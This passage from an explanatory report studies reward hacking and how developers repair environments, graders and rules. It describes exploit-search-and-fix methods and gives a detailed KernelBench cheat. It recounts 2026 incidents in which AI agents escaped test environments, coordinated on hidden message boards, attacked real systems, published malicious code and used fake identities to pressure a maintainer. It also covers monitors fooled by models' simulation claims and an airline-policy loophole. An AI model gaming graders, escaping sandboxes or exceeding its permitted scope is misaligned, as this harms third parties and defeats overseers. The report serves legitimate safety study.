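The real rate was slightly lower. This may be chance, but displacement could also explain it. When a change closes only one route, some agents take another, so each change looks less effective alone than it is in combination.

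The result is encouraging, but Thaman tested finished models and did not train any in the repaired environment, so no model could discover a new exploit and learn it through repeated rewards. Exploit rates in the benchmark rose for all 13 models when Thaman made the tasks harder by lengthening the honest solutions and leaving the shortcuts unchanged. This is a problem for training because developers look for tasks near the limit of a model's ability, since it learns little from tasks that it always or never solves.

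### Models that search for exploits and repair them

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automated both the search for exploits and the repair. They asked whether a weaker model could secure an environment against stronger ones, since designers have to prepare for models that do not exist yet.

The method first moves the grader to a separate container and copies over only the files needed for grading. A model acting as the hacker then gets three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task. It may read the grader's code, which helps make up for its lesser ability. If it succeeds, a second model, the fixer, proposes a change to the environment, the grader or the list of files to copy. A review must confirm that the change does not weaken the tests, known honest solutions must still pass, and a model with no hints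 must still be able to solve the task. The hacker then attacks the repaired version, and the cycle runs for up to 15 rounds.

The team used two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 for the hardening and three stronger models for the final attacks. They applied the method to two sets of command-line tasks, Terminal Bench and SETA, and to KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips. Claude Opus 5 was the most successful attacker in most conditions. Its success rates, as a percentage of attempts, were:

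| Tasks | Stage | Honest solving | Attack | Attack with the grader's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 99.3 |
| | Grader moved | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
| | Fully hardened | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |
| SETA | Original | 95.3 | 90.1 | 98.9 |
| | Grader moved | 96.3 | 62.8 | 95.1 |
| | Fully hardened | 90.3 | 35.1 | 74.2 |
| KernelBench | Original | 98.7 | 93.1 | 98.1 |
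| | Grader moved | 100.0 | 3.1 | 92.5 |
| | Fully hardened | 98.1 | 0.0 | 81.1 |

The weaker models made exploitation harder for a stronger one, and the recorded model cost was low, at about $1.45 per Terminal Bench task. But an attacker who could read the grader's code still succeeded most of the time. Later rounds also helped less, with that attacker's success rate on Terminal Bench falling by 19 percentage points in the first two rounds and by only 4 in the last five.

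The ordinary attack figures are probably too optimistic for a long training run, even though agents in training usually can't read the grader's code. An agent in training makes far more than three attempts, and a single success is enough for training to start reinforcing an exploit.

Repeated search worked better than one large repair. When the fixer received up to 15 attacks at once and made a single repair under the same checks, Opus 5 still succeeded in 83.3% of attempts with the code visible. A KernelBench task shows why. The first three repairs stopped submitted programs from overwriting the reference answers, reading them or altering the code that produced them. The hacker then wrote a program that gave correct results during the initial check and zeros once the timer started. The fixer began checking the timed results too, so the hacker's next program computed one correct result and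 kept returning it. The fifth repair supplied new inputs for every timed run, much as Zarov and colleagues proposed new programs for every build of the C compiler.

The three checks on each repair were also important. Removing them lowered the success rate of attacks with the code visible to 57.5%, but it also lowered the honest solve rate on Terminal Bench to 71.2%. Some of the extra security came from grading honest work as wrong.

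Xiaomi used a similar search to prepare a real training run. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the developers first deleted build logs, caches and later commits that could reveal a solution, and restricted network access. A "hack agent" then looked for exploits and found many that the developers had not seen in earlier training. They closed these and reran the agent until it could not exploit any of the environments. During training, confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts. With about 25,000 attempts per training step, that could still mean almost 500 exploits per step, plus any that the graders missed.

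A search may find nothing because the searcher was not good enough. When Zarov and colleagues used MiMo's openly released coding tasks, they found the solution still on the project's main branch in 519 of 2,698. Gui cites a post by the testing company Vals AI whose title puts the share of leaking tasks at two-thirds. Xiaomi may have packaged the released tasks differently from those in its own run. If it didn't, the hack agent missed a fairly simple leak in many of them.

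### What a deployed model keeps

Loopholes that were closed in the training environment may be open again when the model is deployed. On a customer's computer, a coding model may have the project's full history and an internet connection that the training company's proxies don't filter. This is sometimes harmless, because a customer who wants a bug fixed may be happy for the model to download a published fix. Doing so is an exploit only when the point of the task is for the model to work out the fix itself. But the customer's tests may be as easy to fool as an unrepaired grader, and the training company can't harden them.

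The effect of a cleaner training signal on a model's habits can carry over to other tasks, though much of the evidence comes from flawed signals. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that learned to write notes to "the reviewer" in training tasks that mentioned one, then began doing so in tasks that never had. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments. In April 2026 it froze its production training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for problems including exploits, broken tasks and faulty settings. It reinstated the flagged environments only after they were repaired.

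Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments known to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its container, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. It had misbehaved less before this training. This is good evidence that habits a model learns in exploitable environments can persist outside them. It is weaker evidence of how much ordinary repairs help, because a normal training run presumably contains a much smaller share of such environments.

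The repairs also depend on people acting on what the audits find. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. In a September 2026 follow-up, Anthropic said that reward hacking in training becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

Closing a loophole may do little to change a habit that a model already has. Gui gave nine models 20 hard tasks from large public projects, in a container with no network and no later commits. Nearly every model still searched for the published fix in some runs, including MiMo-V2.6-Flash, one of the models from Xiaomi's run. Gui believes that models learn this in training environments that leak, but the behavior could also come from general resourcefulness, since there was no comparison model trained only in sealed environments.

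A search in a sealed container earns nothing, so training stops reinforcing it, but the search may reduce the model's reward too little for training to discourage it much. Xiaomi went further and set the reward of confirmed exploits to zero, which is an objective repair. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task, of which 4 copy a leaked fix, 2 succeed honestly and 10 fail. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, 6/16 = 0.375, from each attempt's reward, so copying and honest success both get +0.625. If copied fixes earn zero instead, the average falls to 0.125, honest success gets +0.875 and copying gets −0.125. Training then discourages copying even while the leak is open, but only when the grader catches it.

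## Hardware, outside software and human judges that designers cannot edit

A company that trains a coding model can rebuild its containers, but it can't change the physics of the chips they run on, the software it gets from other companies or the people who judge the results. Outside software can be fixed, but everyone else has to wait for its owner to do it. Human judges can learn, but nobody can edit their judgment directly, as they could edit code. Designers usually still control a related part of the setup, and many of the repairs that worked changed that part instead.

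### Circuits that used whatever was around them

Adrian Thompson published the best-known hardware case in 1996, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Thompson evolved it in a 10-by-10-cell corner of a chip whose wiring can be changed by software. The circuit had no clock, the regular signal that engineers normally use to keep a circuit's parts in step. Thompson loaded each candidate onto the real chip and measured its output, instead of using a simulator.

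After several thousand generations the circuit did the job. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. They presumably affected their neighbours through the power supply or stray electrical coupling. When Thompson moved the design to another part of the same chip, its performance dropped and took about 100 more generations to recover. The circuit was reliable only over roughly the 10 °C temperature range that the chip had experienced during evolution.

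Whether this counts as an exploit depends on the goal. If Thompson wanted one chip to tell two tones apart in one laboratory, the circuit succeeded. Most engineers want a design they can copy onto many chips, and by that standard the score was only a proxy, because it measured performance on a single chip.

Thompson couldn't remove the coupling between cells, but could choose which chips to test on. Thompson's later experiments took the same approach as Jakobi's method, with real chips in place of simulated worlds. They scored each candidate on several chips at once. The chips came from different factories and ran at different temperatures, and the search found a circuit that tolerated the differences.

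If the designer averages each candidate's score across chips, an exploit that fails on most of them can still win by scoring highly enough on the others, as it can in randomised simulators. If the designer instead uses each candidate's score on its worst chip, a single failure is enough to make the exploit lose to honest behaviour. However, one faulty chip can then give a good design a low score.

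Bird and Layzell (2002) describe a similar surprise in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*. They wanted a transistor circuit that would oscillate, meaning it would produce a regular repeating signal by itself. Some high-scoring circuits produced no oscillation of their own. Instead, these circuits amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which they picked up with the circuit board's tracks acting as an aerial.

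Experimenters cannot edit the physics that lets a strip of metal act as an aerial, but they can put the board in a shielded box, switch off nearby computers or repeat the test in another building. A circuit that only amplifies signals from those computers will then score badly. These steps still count as environment repairs. Lehman and colleagues put software and hardware bugs in one category of surprises because a search can expose either, but the repairs differ in scope. A shielded box protects only the boards inside it, whereas Sims could fix an integrator for every creature later tested in the simulator.

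### The time that outside software stays open

A flaw in someone else's program is easier in one respect, because somebody can fix it properly. The trouble is the wait. Suppose people discover λ flaws a day in the software that an agent can reach, and each takes W days on average from discovery to a working repair. If both rates are steady, the number of known flaws open at any moment is

N = λ × W

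By Little's law, the average number of known flaws open at any time is the rate of discovery multiplied by the repair time. If the agent discovers 10 flaws a day and each takes a day to repair, 10 are open on average. If repairs take six months, or about 180 days, 1,800 are open. The increase comes entirely from the longer repair time, since the agent is no better at finding flaws and the programmers are no worse at writing code.

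The formula holds only if owners fix flaws as fast as people find them. If people find 10 flaws a day and owners can fix only 8, the stock of unfixed flaws grows by 2 a day, or 730 a year. The formula also leaves out flaws that nobody has reported. An agent can use a flaw as soon as the agent finds it, which may be long before the owner hears about it. For a designer, W therefore includes the time to notice the exploit, report it, wait for a patch and install it.

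A count of fixed and unfixed flaws may not be a reliable way to estimate W. Suppose researchers have reported 5,000 flaws to the software's owners, who have so far fixed 200, or 4%.

This looks like very slow repair, but the count alone can't give W. Suppose the reports came in evenly over a period T, and every open flaw had the same chance of repair each day. The share fixed by the end would be

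1 − (W/T)(1 − e^(−T/W))

For a share of 4%, the mean repair time W is about 12 times T, the period over which the reports came in. W would be about a year if all the reports came within one month, and about six years if they came over six months. Some owners may also fix a flaw without anyone updating the list. Legal rules can take longer to repair than software.

Designers can sometimes reduce their own exposure before the patch arrives by blocking the faulty feature, disconnecting the program or stopping the agent, but the flaw remains open for everybody else. Three sets of incidents in 2026 tested how well these measures work.

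### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, called the flag. OpenAI had blocked the agents' internet access but let them install software through Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran internally. The server itself had internet access.

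No single wrong setting explains what followed. Many agents shared one login to the server, so they could leave files for each other. In May, during training, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, and by the end of the month agents had also reached the internet through the server. An internal team saw some of this, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the later security response did not know about this message board or grasp its significance. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

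The agents had found a new flaw in Artifactory on June 26. OpenAI recognised the damage on July 5, after the server had crashed, and reported the flaw the next day to JFrog, the only company that could fix the product. By then the agents had known about the flaw for ten days. Without waiting for JFrog, OpenAI took the server offline, withdrew the shared login from new work, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the requests that agents could make. Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

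On July 8 agents got back onto the internet through another unknown flaw in the same server, and set up a new message board by writing messages into the names of folders. This is a clear example of displacement. The first repair closed one hole, but the agents could still share a server connected to the internet, and some still had tasks they could not solve.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) was written by two staff members at the AI evaluation organisation METR and a contractor for the safety research group Redwood Research. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) cites the investigation's figures of about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. Some agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

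OpenAI attributes the intrusion largely to reward hacking, since the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. But they had read online that the grader also checked whether an agent had used the intended method, so many kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's own version of the grader did not check this.

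The intrusion therefore didn't raise the agents' proxy reward, although it caused most of the harm. Under the definition in the first section, obtaining the flag was an exploit but the intrusion was not. Removing the unsolvable tasks might have prevented the intrusion, but repairing OpenAI's grader could not have, because the agents were responding to a grader they had read about.

OpenAI could not do much of the repair itself. JFrog had to patch Artifactory, and Hugging Face had to close the flaws in its own systems and replace the credentials that OpenAI's agents had obtained. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. It realized that its own agents were responsible only on July 20, after a separate alert about its network.

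According to its technical report, OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running, cut outbound connections, removed Artifactory from the research environment and, on July 25, stopped all training and use of the model chiefly responsible. It could have taken these steps in early July. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol are trained or evaluated with tools. It expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also expanding its use of graders that reward an agent for identifying a broken task or stopping safely, which repairs the objective.

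Some evidence suggests that these measures would help. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, and that the production ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software can cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. However, OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so catching the same incident is a fairly easy test. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, and more alerts will not help much if people handle them as they handled the one on June 27.

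According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first saw the incident as a security problem and repaired a server. It later came to see the incident as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks, so it changed the training.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs, six of which broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

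Irregular, an outside company, built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic left the environments connected to the internet. In its prompts, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but did not say which systems were off limits. In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one in four runs. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third case, an internal research model broke into a third company's systems and stopped when it concluded that they were real. In the fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

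Anthropic and Irregular could close the connection without anyone else's help, but they could not undo the effects elsewhere. PyPI's own security systems removed the package after about an hour. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not begin repairs until Anthropic told them. For the earliest case in the first report, the delay was about three months.

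Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and added a classifier that blocks an action when a model appears to be probing its environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each task has a solution. Prompts should also give boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. This last change is sensible and easy to make. If somebody has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, whereas a false claim can mislead a model into treating real systems as simulated.

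It is less clear how much difference better prompts would have made. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had acted on false information, but by September it had changed its mind. It reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with edits that made it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, which had recognised its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, was much less likely to continue when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it carried on in most reruns.

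In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even at 30%, the sandbox would still have to stop many severely harmful actions.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test and its replay

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had deliberately left internet access on. Its *Incident Report* explains that this was standard in its cybersecurity tests because a capable human attacker would have internet access too. In July 2026 it ran one challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, it found 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer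 refused.

The connection was intentional, but the setup had mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to keep their activities off the open internet or not to deceive people, and the runs had no live monitoring. The faulty prompts can't fully explain the behavior, though, because the model sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

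UK AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert. It needed GitHub, which hosted the project, to help remove what the agent had left there and to notify the users the agent had contacted. The project's maintainer, whom the institute had neither chosen nor trained, made the decision that kept the malicious code out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests. UK AISI is also building finer network controls and live monitoring, and checking that tasks have an intended solution.

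In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident to test whether Mythos 5 would have stopped had it known that the maintainer was a real person. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took Mythos 5 to the point where it was about to submit the malicious code, then edited its summary to indicate that the maintainer was a real human unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. The model then had up to 50 turns to continue, while a simulator without internet access supplied the results of its commands.

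The edits did not lower the attack rate. Even with 16 of them, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. The information did reach the model and changed its answers to direct questions. With only about four edits, it usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside its task.

They then added a section to the summary that said not to attack. Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 samples, whereas it had previously attacked in every sample. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but even 31% would be a large fall. In BAITBENCH, prompts that stressed valid results had made little difference. One likely reason is that the ban named the exact action, whereas "produce valid results" leaves the agent to decide what is valid. However, designers can only name actions they have thought of, and UK AISI had not anticipated fake identities.

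These replays took place in simulation, so a model that suspected this had some reason to discount the edits. Järviniemi and colleagues think their main findings about Mythos 5 still hold, partly because many of its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were plainly invalid. For example, it inferred from a configuration file for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI, though human programmers also use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue.

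The researchers built 100 other simulated challenges to see how common the behaviour was. Each had a permitted target, and they counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to anyone else.

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
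| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last column matters for repair. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mostly because it met or expected obstacles, such as those websites put in the way of automated accounts. The 0% may not hold for a more capable model, which might get past them. The low rates for the newer Anthropic models look better, but these models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so evaluation awareness may account for some of the improvement. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because, in 89% of runs, the model described the results of its commands as fabricated in its reasoning.

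### Judges who see only part of what happened

The maintainer who rejected Mythos 5's code was acting as a judge, and the agent used fake identities to try to influence the verdict. Training often depends on judges too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people watch pairs of short clips of an agent and choose the better one. They trained a model to predict these choices and used its predictions as the agent's reward.

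OpenAI's announcement of this work includes a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The judges saw a single camera angle with nothing to indicate depth, so a real grasp and an apparent one looked much the same to them.

In symbols, let s be the true state of the scene, o(s) the picture that the judge sees and H the judge's verdict. The agent earns H(o(s)). If a real grasp s₁ and a fake one s₂ produce the same picture, then

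o(s₁) = o(s₂), so H(o(s₁)) = H(o(s₂))

and no amount of care or training on the judge's part can separate them. The designers can't rewrite H, but they control o. The team added thick white lines to the scene that made depth easier to see, and this solved the problem. A second camera would presumably have worked too.

This repair took little work because the missing information was easy to supply. It would help less when a judge can see everything relevant and still makes a mistake. A reviewer may have every line of a long program on the screen and miss the bug, or a user may rate a flattering answer highly because it is pleasant to read. In such cases the error is in H, and a clearer picture may not correct it. If the judge is reviewing a program, the designer can at least run it and show the reviewer the results.

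Software judges can be misled in a similar way. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Unlike a human reviewer's judgment, a monitor can be edited, and the developer can also change what it sees. Anthropic now asks outside testers to use monitors that are given the permitted scope of the exercise and follow the model's actions and network traffic as well as its reasoning. The traffic shows a connection to a real company's server even if the model calls it a simulation.

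## Loopholes in laws, contracts and company rules

An agent that books flights or prepares tax returns also works under rules that other people wrote. When one of those rules has a loophole, the agent's designer can't edit it, and even the rule's owner usually has to follow a procedure. Someone has to notice the loophole, and a body with authority over the rule has to draft a new version. The people who profit from the loophole then argue against the change. Because people plan around the rules in force at the time, the new version usually applies only to later conduct, and those who used the loophole earlier normally keep what they gained.

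### The paper mills' fuel credit

US paper mills exploited a loophole in a tax credit for alternative fuel. Most US producers have powered their mills since the 1930s by burning black liquor, a liquid left over from turning wood into pulp, as ProPublica's *Biofuel health care mystery demystified* explains. Congress offered businesses a credit of 50 cents for each gallon of alternative fuel they blended with an ordinary fuel such as diesel, and in 2007 it extended the credit to uses outside transport. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Prohibition on Alternative Fuel Credit and Alternative Fuel Mixture Credit*, the blend needed to contain only 0.1% ordinary fuel, and the law set no upper limit on claims. A mill that added one gallon of diesel to 999 gallons of black liquor could therefore collect $499.50 for burning black liquor it would have burned anyway.

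The Associated Press reported in spring 2009 that some paper companies had worked this out in late 2008. Official forecasts had put the cost of the credit at $61 million a year, but a new estimate put it at $3.3 billion.

On June 11, 2009, the Finance Committee published a draft repair that excluded fuels made from paper and pulp by-products from the credit, but only for fuel sold or used after the change became law. A House bill with the same aim followed on June 19 and died in committee (LegiScan, *US HB2967*, 2009). The steelworkers' union wrote that the credit was keeping some mills open, and a spokesman for the paper company AbitibiBowater argued that mills deserved a reward for already using renewable energy. In July, according to *The New Black Gold*, companies asked Congress to extend the credit for at least three years. The dispute was partly about the purpose of the credit, which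 redrafting could not settle. The credit expired on schedule on December 31, 2009, before Congress had agreed on a repair.

By then the companies had found another credit, worth $1.01 a gallon, for fuel made from plant material. Congress closed this loophole in March 2010 through section 1408 of *H. R. 4872*, which excluded any fuel with more than 4% water and sediment or more than 1% ash. The bill was mainly about health care. According to ProPublica, the repair was included because it counted as a saving of about $25 billion over ten years, which made the health reform look cheaper. This may also explain why Congress acted when it did.

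Section 1408 applied only to fuel sold or used from January 1, 2010. In June 2010, lawyers at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) concluded in *Cellulosic Biofuel and "Black Liquor" Producers* (2010) that black liquor from 2009 still qualified for the larger credit. Companies could repay the 50-cent credit and claim the $1.01 credit instead, as The Tax Adviser's *IRS Offers Guidance on Accounting for Black Liquor Credit Repayments* (2013) describes. Natural Resources Canada's *U.S. tax credits continue to pay out* (2013) estimated that the first credit had paid out around $9 billion and the second well over $1 billion. More payments were to come because companies had until 2016 to switch.

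The repair took about 15 months from discovery, and the payments continued for years afterwards. Congress did not take back the 2009 gains, whereas Anthropic could discard three days of training when it found a flaw in its environments.

### Whether AI will find loopholes faster than people close them

In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that AI could overwhelm this kind of procedure. Like software, a tax code turns inputs (financial information) into an output (the amount owed) and contains mistakes, some of which people can exploit. Finding these loopholes has so far taken human expertise, time, creativity and luck. AI systems would not have the same limits, and Schneier thought they might find hundreds or thousands of loopholes, either when asked to or as a by-product of pursuing another goal. Institutions still repair loopholes at a pace suited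 to human opponents. In the repair-rate calculation for outside software, the discovery rate would rise steeply while repair time stayed the same.

Schneier expected defenders to win in the long run, because legislators, journalists or watchdogs could also use AI to search a bill for loopholes before it passed. He also thought ambiguity would be a temporary defence. An AI needs rules and goals in a form it can process, so he expected AI to find loopholes first in finance, where the rules are already close to algorithms, and much later in areas that depend on understanding people.

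Much of the argument about software has come true. In 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited two previously unknown flaws in the same package server within two weeks. Ambiguity has proved a weaker defence than Schneier expected, because language models can read a policy in ordinary prose without anyone translating it into code. They also handled reworded rules in the simulated patent and credit-card settings.

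The evidence about real laws is thinner. A simulation can show that a model finds a loophole, but not how quickly a legislature would respond or how much money would move in the meantime. The black liquor case also suggests that finding the loophole is not always the main problem. The paper companies didn't need AI to find theirs, and they probably burned most of the fuel behind the $9 billion after newspapers had reported it. A tool that checked the 2007 change might have caught the loophole in advance, but it could not have overcome the lobbying that followed. Schneier grants that finding a loophole doesn't mean anyone will fix it.

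Repair is sometimes quick. When a new US tax law capped the deduction for property taxes from 2018, some people tried to avoid the cap by prepaying their 2018 bills in 2017. The IRS ruled before the end of the year that this mostly did not work. It could act quickly because it only had to interpret the law, whereas ending the paper mills' credit needed an Act of Congress.

### Two ways round an airline's policy

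Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a technical report on the model, describes two loopholes the model found by reading an airline's policy closely. The policy is part of τ²-bench, a test from the company Sierra in which an agent plays a customer-service worker who has to follow written rules while helping simulated customers. The airline does not let customers change basic economy bookings. In one workaround, the model cancelled the booking and made a new one, on the grounds that this was not a "modification". In the other, it used a clause that let any passenger change cabin. It upgraded the customer to a cabin with changeable flights and then changed the flight, with the option of moving the customer back down afterwards.

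The test's grader scored refusal as the correct response, so the model lost marks, and its behaviour was therefore not a reward exploit as defined in the first section. The model had found a loophole in its instructions and used it for the customer's benefit. Anthropic thinks sympathy drove this. In one run, the model's reasoning described a bereaved customer's situation as heartbreaking.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents the upgrade as an insightful and legitimate solution, since the policy permitted each step and the customer paid more for the better cabin. It also acknowledges that such behaviour could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The model's system card says that these steps led to an outcome the policy was meant to prevent.

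The right reading depends on why the airline has the rule. If it sells inflexible tickets cheaply so that people who want flexibility will pay more, a customer who buys an upgrade has paid for the flexibility, and the airline loses little. Moving the customer back to basic economy afterwards is harder to defend, especially if the airline refunds the difference. If the airline wants basic economy passengers to stay on their original flights whatever they pay, even an upgrade with no later downgrade defeats the purpose of the rule.

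Anthropic found that the behaviour disappeared when the airline policy stated that its intent was to prevent any path to a modification. This wording ruled out an outcome, so its author did not have to list the methods, whereas the ban in the UK AISI replays named one exact action. The result is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about these loopholes, and the test gave the model no reward for using them.

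The benchmark needed repairs too. Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the original airline tasks and 87.8% on a version that Anthropic had corrected. Anthropic fixed other errors along with the loopholes, so the gap does not measure how often the model used them. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in an earlier version of the test, and *SABER* (2025) found that some of them contained contradictory booking policies. A low score on such tasks may be a poor measure of whether a model respects rules.

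### Rules that judge purpose

Tax authorities have relied on statements of purpose for much longer. A general anti-avoidance rule lets them deny the tax benefit of a transaction that a taxpayer arranged mainly to get it, even if every step complied with the wording of the law. The nearest US equivalent is the economic substance doctrine, which judges developed over decades. Congress wrote it into the tax code in section 1409 of the same 2010 bill, directly after the section on black liquor. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax.

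These rules are an older form of objective repair. A legislature uses a tax code much as a designer uses a reward function, to reward some kinds of conduct more than others. Section 1408 removed the reward for one kind of fuel, while section 1409 can remove rewards for schemes that nobody has invented yet.

There is some evidence that general anti-avoidance rules reduce tax avoidance. *The general anti-avoidance rule* (Cowx and Kerr, 2024) compared firms in countries that adopted or strengthened such a rule with firms elsewhere, before and after the change. Tax avoidance fell by an economically significant amount, under economic substance rules as well as conventional anti-avoidance rules. The effect was strongest among firms that had avoided the most tax beforehand and in countries where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof. *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax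 avoidance* (Leung, Richardson and Taylor, 2019) studied 517 Chinese firms from 2006 to 2010 and found less avoidance after China introduced its rule in January 2008. This evidence is weaker because China cut its main corporate tax rate on the same date. Some avoidance continued in both studies.

Tests of purpose make the law less certain. A mill can measure whether its fuel contains more than 4% water, but it can't be sure a judge will find its purpose substantial. This uncertainty may lead some firms to give up legitimate transactions or take their business to another country. *Anti-Tax Avoidance Rules and the Real Effects on Foreign Direct Investment* raises that possibility and notes that there is little evidence on it so far.

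Purpose-based rules also need courts. Officials have to infer a taxpayer's purpose from documents and circumstances, and the tax authority has an interest in the answer because it collects the money. An independent court hears both sides and explains its decision, which shows later taxpayers where the limits are. Without courts, a rule against avoidance would almost let the tax authority decide what everyone owes.

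A purpose test is harder to apply when the reward exists to change behaviour. A haulage firm that switches to blended fuel because of a tax credit has a tax motive, and so does a paper mill that adds diesel to its black liquor, but Congress wanted the haulage firm to switch. The IRS's *Black Liquor; Calculating the Claim* (2010) instead followed the wording and allowed the credit on the whole volume of black liquor, including its water and minerals that absorb energy in the boiler. Asking whether the blending replaced any fossil fuel would have distinguished the mill from the haulage firm. Similarly, training pushes an agent towards reward whether it works honestly or not, so a grader learns little by asking whether the agent acted for the reward. The grader has to be told the purpose of the reward and check whether the result served it.

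### Contracts that work despite their gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. Human contracts are usually incomplete, meaning they don't specify what should happen in every situation. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) attributes this to mistakes, the difficulty of enforcement and the effort of thinking through and writing down every case. It points to similar problems in designing AI objectives.

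Yet people rely on incomplete contracts every day. Suppose the warehouse owner hires a human porter and pays a dollar for each beep of the scanner. The contract doesn't forbid scanning one parcel 48 times, but the porter knows that the owner would refuse to pay, that colleagues would call it cheating and that a court would probably side with the owner. The porter therefore infers the missing rule without anyone going to court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on building AI that can do the same, by reproducing how people connect a contract to the laws and norms around it.

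An AI agent would need something to supply the norms, decide disputed cases and make those decisions affect what it does. Language models already know many of the norms, but BAITBENCH suggests that knowing them is often not enough to make the models follow them. Developers' written principles are one attempt to give models a reason to do so. During training, a grader that sets the reward for confirmed exploits to zero, as Xiaomi's did, does part of what a court does.

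The comparison fails once the model is deployed. The porter has wages and a reputation to lose, but a model owns nothing that a court could take. Any court judgment is against the company that built or used the model, and it changes the model's behaviour only if the company then retrains or restricts the model.

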